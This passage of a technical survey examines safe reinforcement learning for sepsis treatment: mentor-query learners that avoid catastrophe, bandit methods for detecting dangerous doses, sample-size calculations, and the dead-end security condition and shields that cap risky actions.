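Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, dealt with that danger directly. In each round the learner sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who then shows what they would do. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The overall chance of survival is therefore the product of the payoffs,

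μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

where *T* is the number of rounds. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's.

Because the payoffs are multiplied, small risks compound. A learner with a payoff of 0.999 in every round looks nearly perfect on average, but its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is only 37 per cent. Plaut and colleagues therefore wanted the *total* regret to approach zero as *T* grows, while the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question also approaches zero. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

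They assumed that advice carries over between similar situations. If *x* is the current situation, *x′* an earlier one and m(x′) the mentor's action there, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and *L* is a constant. In other words, using advice from a slightly different case costs only slightly more risk.

### Why occasional questions may not be enough

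This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor a question shrinks to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that in the worst case the learner almost certainly does not survive, although the mentor is certain to.

The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe, so advice about one section doesn't help in any other. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and *L* = 1, at least 9,000 sections get no question, and the learner guesses wrongly in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

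The learner could ask once in each of the 10,000 sections, but the theorem concerns the worst case, and a worse case would have more sections. Real mentors are rarely this erratic. Few doctors would switch drugs at random with every tiny change in blood pressure, and it would be impossible to learn from one who did.

The positive result excludes such mentors because it requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which the policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "give the drug if lactate is above some level" have a VC dimension of 1. The cut-off can be set to treat or not treat any single patient, but given two patients, no cut-off treats only the one with lower lactate.

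If this dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated on a few values, there is a learner whose total regret and rate of asking both approach zero. If the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity, is finite, the same is true even when an opponent picks the situations.

### How the learner recognises an unfamiliar situation

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. In occasional, randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of any policy that would have acted differently. In other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.

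Before taking a proposed action, the learner searches its stored cases for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose *that same action*. If the distance between that situation and the current one is above a threshold, the learner asks the mentor. Otherwise it goes ahead. Suppose the proposed action is a large dose of fluid for a patient with failing kidneys. If the mentor gave every similar patient on file a small dose, the learner asks, no matter how many such patients there are.

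The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the familiarity test limits the harm from each one. A wrong action that passes the test adds a risk of at most *L* times the threshold, under the assumption about similar situations. Both are needed, because a single unfamiliar mistake could be fatal and many small risks could add up to disaster.

### From survival to good results

Most tasks require more than survival. The 2025 paper extends the approach to a learner that must also collect reward, in an environment with permanent traps, infinitely many states and no restarts. It also uses a stricter comparison between the learner and its mentor. Cohen and colleagues compared the two from the learner's current position, so a learner already in a trap could score well. Plaut and colleagues started both from the same place, so if the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner ends up in Hell, the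 learner's regret grows at every step.

They proved that a learner with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also collects nearly as much reward as the mentor. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, and the learner's total shortfall in avoiding catastrophe over *T* steps is at most ε, whatever the payoffs. Then its total shortfall in reward is at most (*T* + 1)ε, because a learner that almost never departs from the mentor in ways that matter reaches almost the same states. With ε = 0.001 and a million steps, it collects at most about 1,000 fewer units of reward than the mentor.

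Earlier work had reached similar conclusions for a finite number of states. Kosoy also showed that a learner can outperform a mediocre mentor and approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) takes another approach to very general environments. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner assumes that something new might bring a large loss. Once it has been getting good rewards, it therefore has little reason to try anything new. It also hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls too low. If the assumed loss is large enough, the learner will never be the first to trigger a catastrophe that a short program can describe. The mentor must know a safe action but doesn't have to recognise every danger. However, no computer can run the method exactly,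 and it also blocks harmless novelty.

### What asking costs

The 2021 argument compares recommending the best action with avoiding dangerous ones. A third option is to ask someone who knows the dangers, which can prevent a disaster that has never appeared in any record.

Asking a mentor does less to find the best treatment. If doctors have never tried a dose, the doctor the learner asks does not know its effect either. The learner is guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor, so it can share the mentor's bad habits. With the simulated physician who withheld antibiotics as its mentor, a learner could meet the guarantee and still lose patients whom antibiotics would have saved. Plaut and colleagues accepted this limitation in 2024, arguing that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application altogether.

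The number of questions is also a problem. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2025 bound allows the learner to ask questions on a fraction T^(−1/(2n+2)) of its steps, where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of measurements describing a state. With two measurements and a million steps, this is 10 per cent. With the 64 numbers that Fatemi and colleagues used, it is 90 per cent, and it would fall to 10 per cent only after 10¹³⁰ steps. These are upper limits, and a real learner might need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues suggested that starting from a set of past records could help considerably, because the learner would not have to ask about every kind of situation. They also assumed that the learner can measure similarity perfectly, which no existing system can do.

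The mentor must also answer before the learner acts. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, noted that this may be too expensive or impractical when many systems are in use, and studied a learner that can decline to act instead of asking a mentor. It experiments only near familiar situations, where the possible harm is limited, and stops wherever acting proves harmful. Its average loss shrinks to zero for any fixed distribution of situations, but no learner can guarantee this if every situation is far from the familiar ones.

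Declining to act must also be safe, and in septic shock it is not, because giving no fluid and no vasopressor is itself one of the 25 treatments and may be the fatal one. The treating doctor cannot always act as the mentor either, since the system is meant to help that doctor with a decision they are unsure about. A more experienced colleague could do it if one is free in time. If not, the doctor can still use records of treatments that ended badly for similar patients.

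## When is a dangerous action easier to recognise than the best one?

The third step of the 2021 argument is that records may show that one treatment usually ends badly even when they cannot show which treatment is best. The simplest test is a single decision. Suppose each patient receives one dose, with no later treatment, and then lives or dies, and that patients on different doses were equally ill to begin with, which is often untrue of hospital records. Fatemi and colleagues also call avoidance an "exponentially smaller" problem than finding the best policy, but they are referring to sequences of decisions. For one decision, recognising a dangerous dose can be easier only if it requires fewer patients than finding the best dose.

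### Counting the patients

A researcher who wants to rank two doses has to compare their death rates. *Statistical primer*, a guide to choosing sample sizes, gives a standard formula. If the true death rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average, the number of patients needed on each dose is

n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constants z₁ and z₂ depend on how much error the researcher will tolerate. With z₁ = 1.96, two equally good doses will look different 5 per cent of the time. With z₂ = 0.842, the researcher will detect a real difference 80 per cent of the time. With these values, distinguishing a 10 per cent death rate from a 12 per cent one takes about 3,840 patients on each dose.

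Trial planners face numbers of this size. According to the protocol for *The Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis (PRECISE) Trial*, a study of intravenous fluids, the trial would need 1,001 patients in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 6 to 3 per cent, and 2,493 in each group to detect a fall from 6 to 4 per cent.

To show that a dose is dangerous, the researcher needs patients on that dose only, and a threshold p₀, the highest death rate that anyone would accept. If the true rate is p, the matching formula is

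n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p(1 − p))]² / (p − p₀)².

Here z₁ is 1.645, because the only false alarm that matters is calling a dose dangerous when its death rate is within the threshold. For a dose that kills 60 per cent of patients and a threshold of 30 per cent, the formula gives 16 patients, or 20 with the stricter value of 1.96. With 17 patients, an exact calculation supports calling the dose dangerous if nine or more die. A dose that kills exactly 30 per cent of patients would fail this test 4 per cent of the time, and the 60 per cent dose would fail it 80 per cent of the time.

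Identifying a dose that kills 60 per cent of patients can take just 17 patients, while choosing between two good doses takes thousands. But if the dose kills 31 per cent, showing that it exceeds the threshold takes about 13,100 patients. The table compares the two tasks at the same gap, with rounded numbers.

| Gap between death rates (percentage points) | Patients needed to show that a dose exceeds a 30% threshold | Patients needed on each of two doses, if the better one has a 10% death rate |
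|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,100 | 14,800 |
| 2 | 3,290 | 3,840 |
| 5 | 530 | 690 |
| 10 | 140 | 200 |
| 20 | 35 | 62 |
| 30 | 16 | 32 |

For a given gap, recognising a deadly dose and recognising the best dose take broadly similar numbers of patients per dose, and halving a small gap roughly quadruples both numbers. The deadly dose is easier to recognise here because it is 30 points above the threshold, while the best dose is only two points ahead of the second-best.

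Such gaps may well be typical. Doctors tend to drop treatments that are clearly worse than the alternatives, so the remaining candidates for the best treatment probably have similar outcomes. Choosing correctly among these also matters less for any one patient than avoiding a dangerous treatment. Picking the dose with 12 per cent mortality over the one with 10 per cent causes two extra deaths per 100 patients, while picking the one with 60 per cent causes 50. Sepsis is so common that two extra deaths per 100 patients still adds up to a great many.

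### Contests and exams

The theory of bandit problems extends this comparison to any number of options. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player faces a row of arms, each with an unknown average payout, and learns about an arm only by pulling it. In the medical case, each dose is an arm, and treating a patient with that dose is a pull.

Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, likened finding the best arms to a "contest" and finding every arm above a threshold to an "exam". The difficulty of both depends on

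H = Σ 1/Δᵢ²,

where Δᵢ is the gap for arm *i* and the sum covers all the arms. In an exam, the gap is the distance from the arm's average to the threshold. In a contest to find the single best arm, it is the distance to the best arm or, for the best arm itself, to the runner-up. If the learner may be wrong with probability at most δ, and δ is small, the number of pulls it needs is proportional to H × ln(1/δ) in both cases.

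Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, worked out the contest more exactly. For payouts that follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the best possible method needs about T\* × ln(1/δ) pulls on average, where

2σ²H ≤ T\* ≤ 4σ²H.

Suppose five doses have death rates of 10, 12, 15, 20 and 60 per cent. The table shows what each dose adds to H in a contest and in exams with thresholds of 30 and 13 per cent.

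| Death rate | Contest | Exam, 30% threshold | Exam, 13% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,500 | 25 | 1,111 |
| 12% | 2,500 | 31 | 10,000 |
| 15% | 400 | 44 | 2,500 |
| 20% | 100 | 100 | 204 |
| 60% | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Total (H) | 5,504 | 211 | 13,820 |

Checking the doses against a threshold is 26 times easier than finding the best dose when the threshold is 30 per cent, but two and a half times harder when it is 13 per cent. The 60 per cent dose adds very little to any of the totals, including the total for finding the best dose. A learner looking for the best dose can therefore also rule out this deadly one long before it can tell which of the top two is better.

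Locatelli and colleagues also proved that their method for checking arms against a threshold will find the best arm if the learner already knows the highest average payout and uses it as the threshold.

Much of the apparent advantage of avoidance comes from comparing a strict search for the best dose with a loose test for danger, but the search can be loose too. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) gives a minimum number of pulls for a learner that may return any arm within ε of the best. Arms closer together than ε no longer drive up that number. If a doctor will accept any dose within ten points of the best, the search's total in the example falls from 5,504 to a few hundred, close to the total for the easier danger test.

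A hospital system could use a threshold to recommend a drug dose that is good enough, as well as to rule out one that is too dangerous. In *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback*, Kano, Honda and colleagues (2017) studied a learner that announces an arm as soon as it can certify that the arm's average payout reaches a set level. Their examples included dose-finding trials, where patients are scarce and finding a satisfactory dose quickly may be worth more than finding the best one late. Near-ties between the best arms do not slow this learner down, because it compares each arm with a fixed number rather than with the other arms. It can also conclude that no arm is good enough, whereas a search for the best arm always selects one.

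*Multi-thresholding Good Arm Identification with Bandit Feedback* (2025) extends the problem to several thresholds at once. The number of samples its guarantee requires still grows with the inverse square of the gap.

### Condemning one dose and clearing all of them

A researcher can show that a set of doses contains a dangerous one with evidence about that dose alone, but needs evidence about every dose to show that none is dangerous.

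Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, measured the difference for a learner that must decide whether the lowest average in a set is below a threshold γ. In medical terms, the averages are survival rates. For small δ, the best possible method needs about T\* × ln(1/δ) pulls, where

T\* = 1/d(μ\*, γ) if the lowest average μ\* is below γ, and

T\* = Σ 1/d(μₐ, γ), summed over every arm *a*, if all the averages are above it.

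The function *d* measures how easily data can tell one rate from another. For outcomes such as life and death,

d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

The value of d is the same for death rates as for survival rates. d(0.60, 0.30) is 0.192, about 800 times d(0.31, 0.30), which is 0.00024. This ratio is close to the ratio of the patient numbers calculated earlier.

Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues (2019), in *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem*, studied the same asymmetry with cancer diagnosis as an example, where one diseased spot settles the matter but a clean result requires checking everywhere. They used two thresholds with a grey zone between them. An arm is bad if its average loss is at least θ_U and harmless if it is below θ_L, and an arm in between may get either verdict. If the worst arm is bad and has an average loss of μ₁, the expected number of pulls is greater than

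(1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ) / d(μ₁, θ_L).

If every arm is harmless, the minimum is the sum of a similar term for each arm, with θ_U in place of θ_L. With a grey zone from 25 to 35 per cent, an error rate of 5 per cent and the usual 25 dose pairs, the minimum is about 10 patients if one pair kills 60 per cent of patients, and about 395 if every pair kills 10 per cent. Both figures are lower limits, and the first is optimistic because the learner doesn't know in advance which pair to suspect.

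These results assume that the learner chooses which arm to pull next. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that when a dangerous arm exists, the ideal allocation gives almost all the pulls to the worst arm. Doctors rightly do the opposite, and a researcher working from their records has to accept their allocation.

### Where the advantage disappears

A dangerous dose is hard to recognise when its risk is close to the threshold, as with the 31 per cent dose. Missing it is less serious than the figure of 13,100 patients might suggest, because it is only slightly worse than a dose that everybody accepts. But a researcher cannot solve the problem by moving the threshold, which should reflect the risk that patients and doctors will tolerate. A fixed threshold also gives little guidance for very sick patients. If all 25 doses have a 60 per cent death rate, they all exceed the threshold, and the doctor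 learns that the patient is in danger but not what to do.

The advantage also disappears for dangerous treatments that doctors already avoid. If doctors give a dose to one in 100 patients in some state, a hospital must treat about 1,700 such patients to record 17 uses, or about 17,000 if they give it to one in 1,000. To evaluate a policy from records, Yin and colleagues require that the probability that the policy takes an action, divided by the probability that the doctors took it, be finite. For a policy of always giving this dose, the ratio is 100 in the first case, 1,000 in the second, and infinite if nobody ever gave the dose.

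Doctors rarely give a dose they know is lethal, so past records contain few cases of it, and a system trained only on those records may have no evidence against it. Past records are therefore most useful for identifying dangerous treatments that doctors use often, presumably without knowing the danger.

A few cases can still be informative when the outcome is extreme. If a dose has a death rate of 30 per cent, the chance that three patients in a row die is less than 3 per cent, so three deaths out of three are some evidence of danger. ICU-Sepsis sets a minimum number of uses, which would exclude this evidence. But a system testing 1,000 doses with a 30 per cent death rate in this way would raise about 27 false alarms.

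Stricter tests remove most false alarms and, if the gap is large, require only moderately more patients. With 25 doses to test in one state, a researcher can allow each test a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 per cent. Detecting the 60 per cent dose then takes about 34 patients instead of 16. If the researcher tests all 2,238 supported combinations in ICU-Sepsis, detecting it takes about 58. For a small gap, the correction adds thousands of patients to the 13,100 already needed.

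Rare catastrophes are harder still. If the true death rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no deaths in *n* patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest death rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a doctor has given a drug to 20 patients and none has died, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the death rate is about 14 per cent, so the doctor cannot rule out that the drug kills about one patient in seven. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 patients without a death.

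Drug safety researchers use a shortcut called the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the rate of a side effect not seen in *n* patients at 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says the rule suits samples of more than 30, and that anyone relying on a count of zero should also ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a formula that lets the researcher choose the confidence level. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit for 20 patients rises from 14 to 21 per cent. These are upper limits, not estimates of the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make a side effect that nobody has seen look more common than it is.

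When a harm also occurs without the treatment, judging whether the treatment is dangerous still requires a comparison. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given an inhaled painkiller. If none had liver problems, the true rate would almost certainly be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in such a group even without the drug, so they added patients who had not received it.

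Even a drug far above the threshold can be hard to detect if harm is rare. Suppose people will tolerate one death per 1,000 patients and a drug causes one per 100. That is ten times the tolerated rate, yet a test that rejects the drug after two deaths needs about 300 patients to detect it 80 per cent of the time. The 60 per cent dose was only twice the permitted level, but it is easy to detect because it kills often.

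### Dangerous, acceptable or unknown

A fixed set of records can lead to one of three verdicts on a treatment. The verdict is "dangerous" if even the lowest plausible estimate of the treatment's death rate is above the threshold, "acceptable" if even the highest is below it, and "unknown" if the plausible range includes the threshold.

With 17 patients and a threshold of 30 per cent again, nine or more deaths show that the dose is dangerous, one or none shows that it is acceptable, and two to eight leave it unknown. A dose that nobody has tried is also always unknown. A good dose, with a true death rate of 10 per cent, would be classed as acceptable only 48 per cent of the time. In most of the remaining cases it would be unknown, even though its death rate is a third of the threshold.

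A dose is "unknown" when there is too little evidence to judge it, so it may be the best or the worst, whereas a dose in the grey zone of Tabata and colleagues has a middling death rate. In a bandit problem, the learner can keep pulling an arm until the doubt is gone, but a hospital working from past records cannot test a dose further.

The 2021 argument covers only treatments shown to be dangerous. Fatemi and colleagues wrote that the security condition restricts a policy "if any knowledge exists" about dead-ends or immediate death. Without such knowledge, the argument gives no reason to limit a treatment or to assume it is safe.

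Someone therefore has to choose a rule for the unknown treatments, and the choice can matter more than the list of dangerous ones. In the earlier example of five tried dose pairs, one of them dangerous, excluding only what is shown to be dangerous leaves 24 pairs available, including the 20 that nobody has tested, while allowing only what is shown to be acceptable leaves at most four and may exclude the best treatment. In ICU-Sepsis, random dosing saved most simulated patients under one assumption about unsupported actions and almost none under another.

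When a system only advises, the doctor judges the unknown treatments and will not usually give a bizarre dose just because no warning appears. A system that acts on its own lacks this safeguard unless its designers add one.

Even with a doctor in charge, the software can make a treatment with unknown risk look acceptable. Fatemi and colleagues' neural networks produce a value for every dose pair in every state, including pairs doctors never used there, and the researchers acknowledged that the networks were probably extrapolating beyond the data. A low risk estimate based on 500 patients looks the same on a screen as one based on none, unless the designers also show how many similar cases each estimate is based on.

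## How can a policy be limited in proportion to an action's danger?

Under the rule Fatemi and colleagues chose, the more likely a treatment is to end in disaster, judging from the records, the less often a policy may choose it. A ban above a fixed level of risk, say 80 per cent, would treat a 79 per cent danger and an 81 per cent danger very differently.

### The security condition

For treatment *a* in state *s*, let P_D(s,a) be the probability that the patient's next state is a dead-end, and F_D(s,a) the probability that the patient dies before the next decision. For any number λ between 0 and 1, the security condition is

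if P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) ≥ λ, then π(s,a) ≤ 1 − λ.

The condition must hold for every λ at once. If the two probabilities add up to 0.7, it applies with λ = 0.5 and with λ = 0.6, but λ = 0.7 gives the strictest limit, which is 30 per cent. The condition therefore amounts to

π(s,a) ≤ 1 − P_D(s,a) − F_D(s,a).

An earlier version appears in *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a Microsoft patent application by Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020). It covers dead-ends but not immediate death, and it applies to a learner that explores by trial and error. Such a learner has a reason to keep choosing at random among its options, but a doctor usually doesn't.

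Nobody can apply the condition directly to hospital records, because it requires a list of all the dead-ends, and patients in a dead-end are still alive and under treatment. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a limited version of this difficulty for robot control. Two actions can be equally likely under the robot's policy and have the same immediate reward and cost, even though one leaves a safe way to succeed and the other leaves none. A rule that uses only these quantities cannot choose between them. Fatemi and colleagues needed a quantity that carries information about the final outcome back to earlier decisions, which a value function does.

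### Scoring only the final outcome

They defined two learning problems on the same records. The first gives a reward of −1 when the patient dies, and the second gives +1 when the patient leaves intensive care alive. All other rewards are 0, and neither problem uses discounting. Q_D\*(s,a) and Q_R\*(s,a) are the highest values that any policy can achieve in the two problems after treatment *a* in state *s*, and V_D\*(s) and V_R\*(s) are the values of the best treatment in that state.

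In the first problem, every completed stay scores either −1 or 0, so the average score is the negative of the share of patients who die. For example, if 30 in 100 die, the average is −0.3. So −Q_D\*(s,a) is the lowest probability of death that any later care can achieve after treatment *a*. Microsoft describes 1 + Q_D\*(s,a) as the "maximum hope of a positive outcome".

Discounting would break this link. In the trap of the Life-Gate game, each step moves the player one cell towards the death gate with probability 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player one cell from the gate would have a value of −0.96 and a player seven cells away a value of −0.40, although both are certain to die. A player who has an even chance of dying at the next step and is safe afterwards would have a value of −0.5, which is worse than that of the player seven cells from the gate. Without discounting, every cell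 in the trap has a value of −1.

Combining death with other costs can also make a planner prefer a dead-end to a chance of success. Kolobov and colleagues considered a planner that adds a penalty for reaching a dead-end to its ordinary costs. Suppose the penalty is 100, and in some state the only action costs 10.1 and leads to a dead-end nine times in ten and to the goal once in ten. The expected cost is 10.1 + 90 = 100.1, which is worse than the 100 for being in a dead-end. Such a state can exist for any size of penalty. Q_D\* avoids the problem because it counts only deaths.

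### Why the score gives a cap

The value of a treatment is an average over the states that may follow it:

Q_D\*(s,a) = Σ T(s,a,s′) × [r + V_D\*(s′)].

Here T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, *r* is the reward for that move, and the sum covers every possible next state. The next states fall into four kinds.

| Next state | Reward | Best value from there | Contribution to Q_D\*(s,a) |
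|---|---|---|---|
| Death | −1 | 0 | −F_D(s,a) |
| Dead-end | 0 | −1 | −P_D(s,a) |
| Recovery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other state | 0 | minus the lowest achievable risk of death | −M_D(s,a) |

M_D(s,a) is the probability that the patient avoids both death and a dead-end at this step but dies later despite the best possible care. Adding the contributions, changing the sign and leaving out (s,a) for brevity gives

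−Q_D\* = P_D + F_D + M_D.

M_D is a probability and cannot be negative, so

1 + Q_D\*(s,a) ≤ 1 − P_D(s,a) − F_D(s,a).

A policy that keeps π(s,a) at or below the cap, 1 + Q_D\*(s,a), therefore satisfies the security condition for every λ, without needing a list of dead-ends. The cap is stricter than the condition requires by exactly M_D.

The score also identifies dead-ends. No value is below −1, so an average of values can equal −1 only if all of them do. A treatment with a value of −1 must lead either to death or to a state where every treatment has a value of −1, and the same reasoning applies from there. Any route to recovery, however unlikely, would raise the value above −1.

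The matching equation for good outcomes is Q_R\* = P_R + F_R + M_R, where P_R is the probability of reaching a rescue state, F_R the probability of immediate recovery and M_R the probability of recovering by some less certain route. Fatemi and colleagues derived from it that a policy will use the reliable treatments often enough if it chooses each treatment with probability at least Q_R\*(s,a). This minimum is hard to use as a rule. If two treatments each guarantee recovery, each has a minimum of 1, and no policy can always choose both. If every stay ends in either recovery or death, Q_R\* equals 1 + Q_D\*, so the minimum for each treatment equals its cap, and these numbers seldom add up to 1. In practice, the researchers used Q_R to check the warnings from Q_D.

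### Thresholds and the Life-Gate grid

A warning system needs a cut-off as well as a cap. Fatemi and colleagues proved that some cut-off separates the treatments that are certain to lead to a dead-end or immediate death from all the others. In a finite problem, it can be found from the highest risk below 100 per cent that any treatment carries. If that risk is 97 per cent, every cut-off between −1 and −0.97 works, no matter how long patients survive in the dead-ends.

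The theorem does not give the cut-off, which may be extremely close to −1. If one treatment carries a risk of 99.9 per cent, a learner has to estimate risks to within a tenth of a percentage point to tell it from one with a risk of 100 per cent. A cut-off also exists for Q_R\*, separating treatments that are certain to lead to recovery or a rescue state from the rest. Fatemi and colleagues used a low Q_R to confirm a suspected dead-end, but a value below this cut-off means only that recovery is uncertain, which is true of most patients. A high Q_R is more informative because it rules out a dead-end.

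Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) were concerned that overly cautious policies hinder exploration and earn less reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, they drew a boundary around the dead-ends, which leaves the learner as much room to explore as it can safely have.

The Life-Gate grid shows how the thresholds work when the learned values contain errors. In part of the grid, a drift pushes the player to the right with probability 0.4, whatever move the player chooses. The trap lies beyond this area. The researchers used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and stopped training before the values were fully learned. Cut-offs of −0.7 for V_D and 0.7 for V_R still identified most of the trap correctly, but they missed some cells in its top row, and V_R was too low in one corner of the grid. A looser cut-off of −0.2 for V_D would give a warning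 earlier, while the player could still escape.

The grid results confirm that the value of −1 spreads back from the death gate to the entrance of the trap, long before the player dies. But the learner could explore without limit and restart after each death, so the game does not test the claim that limited records are enough.

### A worked example

Suppose a doctor has two options. Action A leads to a dead-end with probability 0.6, to immediate death with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a state in which 20 per cent of patients die even with the best care. Action B always leads to that last state.

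| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| P_D (dead-end) | 0.60 | 0 |
| F_D (immediate death) | 0.10 | 0 |
| M_D (later death despite the best care) | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Total risk, −Q_D\* | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Limit under the security condition | 0.30 | 1 |
| Cap, 1 + Q_D\* | 0.24 | 0.80 |

Fatemi and colleagues proved that a capped policy satisfies their condition, but they did not show how many patients it saves. The calculations in the rest of this example and the test cases after it are not in their paper. They apply the rule to simple numbers and, unless stated otherwise, assume the best possible care after the decision in question.

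A policy that uses A as often as its cap allows loses

0.24 × 0.76 + 0.76 × 0.20 = 0.334,

or 33 per cent of patients. Always choosing B would lose 20 per cent, but the rule does not permit this. Because B's cap is 0.8, the doctor must choose A for at least 20 per cent of patients, and the lowest death rate that any capped policy can achieve is 31 per cent. The cap on B causes 11 deaths per 100 patients that the doctor could have avoided.

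The security condition itself sets no limit on B, because B never leads directly to a dead-end or immediate death. But including M_D in the cap penalises B for a risk that no available treatment avoids. This matters little for a learner that is exploring, because exploration involves varying actions anyway.

### Where the rule permits too much

The caps limit each action separately and place no limit on the total risk. Suppose that 24 of the 25 dose pairs carry a 90 per cent risk of death and the last is perfectly safe. Each dangerous pair has a cap of 10 per cent. A policy that picks uniformly at random chooses each of them only 4 per cent of the time, so it obeys every cap, and it loses

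24 × 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.864,

or about 86 per cent of patients. A policy could even divide its choices equally among ten of the dangerous pairs, never use the safe one, and still comply while losing 90 per cent.

The cap limits the overall death rate only weakly. If a policy obeys it, the risk of each action is at most 1 − π(s,a), so the death rate is at most the sum of π(s,a) × (1 − π(s,a)) over all actions. With *n* actions, this bound can be as high as 1 − 1/n, which is 50 per cent for two actions and 96 per cent for 25. The number of actions depends partly on how researchers define them. If they divide one deadly dose range into ten narrower ones, each with a 90 per cent risk, the cap on the total probability of choosing a dose in that range rises from 10 per cent to 100 per cent, although the drug is just as dangerous as before.

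Small risks also add up over time. Suppose at each of 18 decisions the doctor can choose a harmless treatment or one with a 5 per cent risk of death. The cap limits the probability of choosing the risky treatment to 95 per cent. If a policy chooses it that often, a patient's chance of surviving all 18 decisions is (1 − 0.95 × 0.05)¹⁸, or about 42 per cent. The cap allows this because Q_D\* assumes the best care at every later decision, which this policy does not provide.

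*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difficulty is not limited to one rule. A shield is software that blocks or replaces a system's unsafe actions. Some existing shields block an action if it raises the risk in the current state by more than a set factor, but the paper shows that such local limits do not guarantee any overall level of safety. It also proves that for every tolerated failure rate strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems where no shield can keep every policy within that rate without interfering with some acceptable policy.

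In a small version of the proof, a patient is equally likely to arrive in either of two states. Each state offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the tolerated failure rate is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state is just within the limit, while a policy that takes it in both kills every patient. When the policy chooses the fatal action in the first state, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other, so it cannot distinguish the two policies.

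Heck and colleagues built several compromises. One treats a policy as "innocent" until the risk it has taken exceeds a budget. It cannot guarantee safety, and in their experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. Another treats a policy as "guilty" until it has taken enough safe actions. It is always safe, but in the experiments it permitted no more than a traditional shield, which is very restrictive. A third uses logged behaviour to decide in advance which risks to allow, adding them one at a time while the total stays within the limit. All three need a model with known probabilities, but a hospital has only estimates.

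### Where the rule permits nothing

The caps can also be impossible to obey. If the only two actions carry risks of 0.6 and 0.7, their caps are 0.4 and 0.3, which total 0.7, but a policy's probabilities must add up to 1. In a dead-end, every cap is 0, so any action breaks the rule, including doing nothing. With 25 actions, the caps add up to less than 1 only when the average risk is above 96 per cent.

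Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri's formula always produces a usable policy because it divides each cap by the sum of all the caps. It chooses the two risky actions 57 and 43 per cent of the time, above both caps. This policy loses 64 per cent of patients, while always choosing the less dangerous action loses 60 per cent. If every action is certain to fail, the formula chooses at random.

A relative limit handles this case better. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield that allows an action if its chance of avoiding harm is at least a set fraction of the safest available action's chance. The two actions have chances of 0.4 and 0.3, so with a fraction of 0.9, the cut-off is 0.36 and only the less dangerous action is allowed. At least one action always passes. However, this shield also evaluates each decision separately, so small risks can add up.

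### What exact values would reveal

If every stay ends in either discharge or death, the treatment with the lowest achievable risk of death also has the highest achievable chance of survival. Exact values of Q_D\* would therefore reveal the best treatment as well as the dangerous ones. In the worked example, B has a value of −0.20 and A has −0.76, so a doctor who knew these values would choose B.

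*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) finds dead-ends by solving for the policy that maximises the probability of reaching the goal, then identifying the states from which even that policy never reaches it. To find every dead-end exactly, a planner has to work out the best chance of success from every state.

The two tasks can differ if people care about more than survival. Two treatments might save the same number of patients while one leaves more of them with damaged kidneys, and Q_D\* would not distinguish them. But Q_D\* would be enough for a system that aims only to save lives.

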